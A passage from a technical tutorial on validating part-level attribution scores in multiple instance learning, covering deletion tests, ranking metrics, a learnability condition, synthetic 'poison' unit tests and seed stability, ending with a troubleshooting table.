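| school | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.70 | −0.40 | −0.8 |

The drop for "go" is smaller than its contribution because "to" takes over filters 1 and 3. Both numbers are correct, but the contribution measures how much "go" added to this output, while the drop measures how much lower the output is without "go".

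Insertion instead starts from an empty input and adds words. Adding "go" raises the logit by 2.44, from −0.5 to 1.94. This gives a third score for "go", because "go" now also has the highest value on filter 2.

To test a whole set of scores, one deletes the parts one by one in order of score, measures the drop from the original logit after each deletion, and averages the drops. Deleting "go", "to", "She" and "school" in that order gives drops of 2.06, 2.34, 2.52 and 1.80, an average of 2.18. The average over all 24 orders is 1.08, and the reverse order gives 0.03, so the contributions rank the words much better than chance. AOPC-R, a common measure, makes this kind of comparison with random orders.

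The test uses only the ranking of the contributions, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the result, though checking their sum would reveal the error. The test also favours methods that compute their scores by deletion.

### Deletions that create unnatural inputs

Holding the vectors fixed avoided a serious problem with deleting "go" from the real sentence. Deletion leaves "She to school", which has no verb, so a good grammar checker should still report an error. The logit might hardly fall, and a careless reader would conclude that "go" didn't matter. Replacing "go" with "goes" is a better test because it removes the mistake and leaves a normal sentence, but it requires someone who knows the correction.

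Masks are easier to automate, but the gaps they leave may themselves change the output. One safeguard is to delete the same number of random parts and see how much the output changes. Another is to run both deletion and insertion. Deletion produces its most unusual inputs at the end of the sequence and insertion at the beginning, so agreement between the two is reassuring. Training the network on inputs with random parts missing would prepare it for gaps, but the test would then be measuring a different network.

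*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* argues that this problem does not arise in MIL, because the models accept sets of any size and removed parts do not need to be replaced. This is an advantage for slides, but a slide reduced to one patch is still unlike any slide in training, and some models are very sensitive to the number of parts in a set.

### Comparing scores with held-out local labels

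Deleting "go" can show that the output depends on it, but not that it is an error. Showing that it is an error requires labels on the parts, from inputs not used for training or for setting the cut-off.

Ranking is worth measuring as well as F1, because a bad cut-off can lower F1 even when the scores are good. One ranking measure, NDCG@n, uses only the first n places. Each key part in place i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest possible total. If an input has two key parts and a method ranks them first and third, the total for n = 2 is 1 out of a possible 1.63, so NDCG@2 is 0.61.

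A low score can mean either that the method misdescribed the network or that the network relied on something other than the labelled parts. The ranking of methods can also change with the task. LIME did badly at finding errors in essays, but Bujel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it beat attention at explaining judgements about pairs of sentences, though it ran about 1,000 times slower.

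### Nine methods on the same networks

In *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Evers and Ramchurn compared nine ways of scoring parts on four kinds of MIL network, training each network ten times. The simplest are "Single", which runs each part alone, and "One Removed", which deletes each part in turn. "Combined" averages the two. LIME and SHAP fit a linear model to the network's outputs on subsets of the parts, and each was tested with two ways of choosing the subsets. The paper's own method, MILLI, also fits a linear model, but it first ranks the parts with Single and uses the ranking to choose and weight the subsets. The ninth method uses the network's own scores, such as attention.

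The three main datasets had labelled parts: photographs cut into about 30 segments; the "four bags" digit sets, where the class depends on 8s and 9s; and colon tissue images with an average of 264 patches each. The table gives NDCG@n for the attention-based network.

| Local scores | Photographs | Digits | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Single | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
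| One Removed | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| Combined | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| MILLI | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.810 |

The differences follow from how the parts work together. About 27% of the colon patches, roughly 70 per image, are key parts, so removing one hardly changes the prediction and One Removed does badly. Running each patch alone works well on the colon images because the patches are independent. With the digits, an 8 means something different when a 9 is also present, and MILLI's subsets can capture this.

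MILLI scored an average of 0.85 across the three datasets and four networks, while Combined and one version of SHAP each averaged 0.81. Combined needs only about two runs of the network per part, so it seems a sensible first choice unless the parts are known to interact.

On the deletion test with the digits, Combined and MILLI scored about the same for this network (0.183 and 0.181), although MILLI was much better at ranking the key digits. Attention scored 0.002, no better than a random order. This score makes attention look worse than it is, because the test averaged over all the classes, and each digit has only one attention weight, even though an 8 supports some classes and counts against others. Deleting the most-attended digits lowers some class scores and raises others, so the average can be near zero even when those are the right digits.

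### Why accurate networks can label parts badly

Sentence accuracy on FCE was a poor guide to token accuracy, and there are reasons to expect the same elsewhere. A network can classify a positive input correctly by recognising just one positive part, and Ma and colleagues point out that this tends to be an easy one that looks very different from negative parts. Training then does little to teach the network to recognise the hard ones. For example, if every faulty training sentence contained a misspelling, the network could classify them all correctly without learning to detect wrong prepositions. It would then misjudge new sentences in which a preposition was the only mistake, so accuracy on such sentences is a useful check that needs no token labels.

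Sometimes the global labels contain no information about the parts. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) gives the example of a collection in which every set has both a positive and a negative part. Every set is then labeled positive, so no method can use the labels to tell positive parts from negative ones.

A network may also predict the global label from one part that summarises the rest, as happened when maximum pooling came to select only the last reasoning step. Accuracy on whole inputs cannot reveal this, because the global prediction is still right.

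### A necessary condition for learning part labels

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LadderMIL*, a slide classifier, quote a condition that a network has to meet before one can expect it to learn part labels. It comes from Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* Let H_inst be the set of rules that can label part i from its own vector, and let H_add be the set of extra rules that the network can form using anything outside the part. The condition is

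H_add ⊂ H_inst.

In other words, the rest of the input must not let the network label the part in any way it could not have found from the part alone.

Additive MIL can break the condition because its score for patch i is g(aᵢhᵢ), where the attention weight aᵢ depends on every patch in the slide. Suppose g(z) = max(0, z − 1) and hᵢ = 2. The patch scores 0.6 with a weight of 0.8 but 0 with a weight of 0.3, so the same patch can be positive on one slide and not on another. Conjunctive pooling instead computes aᵢg(hᵢ), so the patch's own score, g(hᵢ), is 1 on both slides and only its weight in the total changes.

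| Design | What the part's score depends on | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each part, then pooling the scores | its own vector | yes |
| Pooling the vectors, then scoring | the pooled vector | no |
| Attention-based MIL | its vector and weights set by all parts | no |
| Additive MIL | its vector times a weight set by all parts | no |
| Conjunctive pooling | its own vector, weighted afterwards | yes |
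| TransMIL, or vectors from a recurrent network | vectors that already mix the parts | no |

Jang and Kwon reached these conclusions. They add that the first design works only if the parts are independent, because otherwise it cannot learn the global label. By the same reasoning, BagNets meet the condition, but Schmaltz's token scores don't because BERT mixes context into every vector.

The verdict on additive models is less certain than it seems. If g is linear and has no constant term, g(aᵢhᵢ) equals aᵢg(hᵢ), so Additive MIL and conjunctive pooling are the same network. Because the weights aᵢ are positive, the scores aᵢg(hᵢ) and g(hᵢ) also give the same labels at a cut-off of zero.

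Jang and Kwon tested the theory on sets of handwritten digits:

| Network | Macro-F1, sets | Macro-F1, digits | AUC, sets | AUC, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based MIL | 0.843 | 0.322 | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | 0.852 | 0.219 | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive MIL | 0.478 | 0.232 | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.792 | 0.643 | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL was the best at classifying whole sets but the worst at classifying individual digits, where conjunctive pooling was clearly best. Additive MIL is harder to judge because it had not learned to classify the sets well either. In a test on time series, position information raised the score for ranking key moments (NDCG@n) from 0.676 to 0.727 when it affected only the attention weights, but lowered the score to 0.642 when it affected only the part scores.

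The condition is wrong for language, because whether "go" is an error depends on its context, and the best token labels on FCE came from vectors that encode a lot of context. "Not learnable" here means that the theory doesn't guarantee that a network will learn good labels, but it may still do so.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee that a network can learn the part labels either, although Wu and colleagues treat it as if it did. Their method, coarse-to-fine self-distillation (CFSD), gives the slide's label to the 5% to 20% of patches with the most attention and trains the attention network on them. They show that this network scores each patch from its own vector and conclude that it can learn the part labels. That does not follow, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. A network that meets it would still learn nothing from the sets in which every label is positive.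 Unmodified CLAM also computes its attention values, before normalising them, from each patch's own vector, so by the same argument it could learn the part labels too.

The results show how little the condition settles. F1 is a percentage, and "tissue patches" are artificial slides assembled from labelled patches.

| Data | CLAM, whole | CLAM, parts | CLAM with CFSD, whole | CLAM with CFSD, parts |
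|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 73.46 | 6.59 | 75.50 | 40.16 |
| Tissue patches | 100 | 9.94 | 100 | 36.47 |
| Camelyon16 | 88.28 | 67.68 | 94.12 | 88.81 |

CFSD helped a great deal in all three cases. But on the tissue patches, its part-level F1 was only 36.47, even though it classified every artificial slide correctly. Its training labels can also be badly wrong. If tumour covers 1% of a slide and the method labels the top 5% as tumour, at least four fifths of those labels are false.

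### Planting evidence with a known answer

When real data leave the cause of a failure unclear, researchers can build data with a known right answer. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, did this to test whether MIL networks satisfy the assumptions their developers claim. They call these tests algorithmic unit tests, after the small checks programmers write for software.

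The first test covers the standard assumption. Every part is a random vector of 16 numbers. Most parts are background, and positive sets also contain one to four parts of a recognisably different kind. As a trap, the test adds a "poison" part with values near −10, which is very easy to spot. This part occurs in every negative set and no positive set during training, but moves to the positive sets at test time.

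A network can therefore learn either to look for positive parts or to call any set without poison positive. Only the first rule fits the standard assumption, under which a harmless part can never make a set negative. Similarly, if every healthy slide in a collection carried a green sticker, a network could learn to call slides without stickers cancerous, and it would then misclassify cancerous slides that were given stickers. A network fails the test if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing, because it has learned the wrong rule.

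In the other two tests, a positive set must contain two kinds of part together. One test adds poison again, and the other changes how often parts occur between training and testing. Its negative sets have one or two copies of a single kind in training but 35 to 40 at test time, so a network that only counts parts gets the answer backwards. Raff and Holt trained each network on 100,000 sets and tested it on 10,000. The table gives the AUCs.

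| Network | Standard test, training | Standard test | Two kinds with poison | Two kinds, changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention-based MIL | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
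| Hopfield network | 0.495 | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |

Four popular designs learned the forbidden rule perfectly. mi-Net passed because it takes the maximum of the part scores, and adding a part can never lower a maximum. CausalMIL, the only recent deep network to pass, was also designed for the standard assumption. Raff and Holt count the Hopfield network as a fifth failure, but it never learned the training data, so by their own rule its test result is inconclusive.

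Some of the other figures also need caution. An AUC of 0.496 on 10,000 sets is indistinguishable from guessing. In the second test, MI-Net had an accuracy of 0, which means every positive set scored below every negative one. This is incompatible with an AUC of 0.827.

Adding harmless parts to a positive input can reveal the same fault in a trained network. In the three-filter example, deleting "school" raised the logit, so a correct word was offsetting part of the evidence for an error. Adding another word with a value of 3.0 on filter 2 would lower the logit to −0.3, and the network would classify the sentence as correct even though it still contained "go". Raff and Holt point to similar attacks on antivirus software, where the attacker adds harmless content to a malicious file. With text, the addition should be a separate correct sentence, because inserting "and Tom" after "She" would correct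 the mistake.

Passing the standard test is weak evidence that a network respects the assumption, because SIL, an older method that deliberately ignores it, also passed. Failing proves that a network can break the assumption, but this matters only where the assumption is true. If healthy tissue is real evidence against a diagnosis, for example, a network should be free to use it. The tests also check only the labels of whole sets, so they don't show whether the local scores would have exposed the poison. Recording which part gets the most extreme score would be easy, and would let the tests evaluate explanations too.

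Later work has extended the approach in a few directions:

- *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) presents a network that passes all of Raff and Holt's tests. It leaves many more accurate methods out of its comparison because they break the assumption, so the cost in accuracy is unclear.
- *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) builds data in which the label depends on relations between parts, which the earlier tests did not examine.
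- *milearn* (2025), a software package, uses artificial sets with known key parts to check whether a model's part weights find them.

### Training again with different seeds

The last check is to train the network several times with different random seeds and compare the scores part by part. If a method samples subsets, as LIME does, one should first rerun it on a single network, because some of the variation may come from the sampling.

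Published averages don't show whether a network would mark the same words if it were trained again. Bujel and colleagues average over five seeds, and Early and colleagues report standard errors of 0.02 or less over ten training runs, but two networks can have the same F1 and mark different words. In "She go to school with two friend", one might mark only "go" and the other only "friend". Each would find one of the two errors, so their F1 would be equal even though they marked no word in common.

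Agreement over all words is also misleading when most words are correct. Two networks that each marked a random 12% of words would agree on 79% of all words. It is better to measure the share of words marked by at least one network that both marked, which would be about 6% by chance.

Scores that vary between seeds may still describe each network correctly, because the networks themselves may differ. But they are a poor basis for local labels, since the words that get marked then depend on the seed. Stable scores can also be wrong if every network learns the same shortcut. For pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends also checking stability across hospitals and scanners, which can expose such shortcuts.

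### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions don't add up to the output | a bias counted once per token, too few integration steps, or a method without completeness | count the bias once, add steps, or check what total the method promises |
| Deleting the top-scoring part changes little | other parts carry the same evidence | delete parts in groups and compare with insertion |
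| Deleting almost any part changes the output a lot | the network is reacting to the gap | replace the part with a natural alternative |
| A positive contribution, but increasing the feature lowers the output | the score covers the whole change from a distant baseline, as in the impossibility theorem | run the network on the exact change of interest |
| Good global accuracy, poor local labels | one easy part is enough, or the scores mix in other parts | label some parts, or score each part from its own vector if context isn't needed |
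| Good ranking of parts, poor F1 | a bad cut-off | set the cut-off on a small labelled sample |
| Nearly every token gets the same high score | the encoder has spread the global label over all the vectors | sharpen the attention or freeze the encoder |
| Only the last reasoning step scores high | maximum pooling over prefixes, the last of which contains the answer | use softmax pooling and check the scores of earlier steps |
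| Harmless additions turn a positive input negative | the network uses a missing cue as evidence | pool part scores by the maximum or noisy-or, if the standard assumption holds |
| Scores change when the method runs again on the same network | too few sampled subsets | sample more subsets |
| Scores change with the training seed, but accuracy doesn't | the global labels leave the local scores undetermined | add part labels or a justified prior, and have a person review the disputed parts |
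| Scores look right at one hospital and wrong at another | a shortcut based on staining or the scanner | test on slides from several sites before use |
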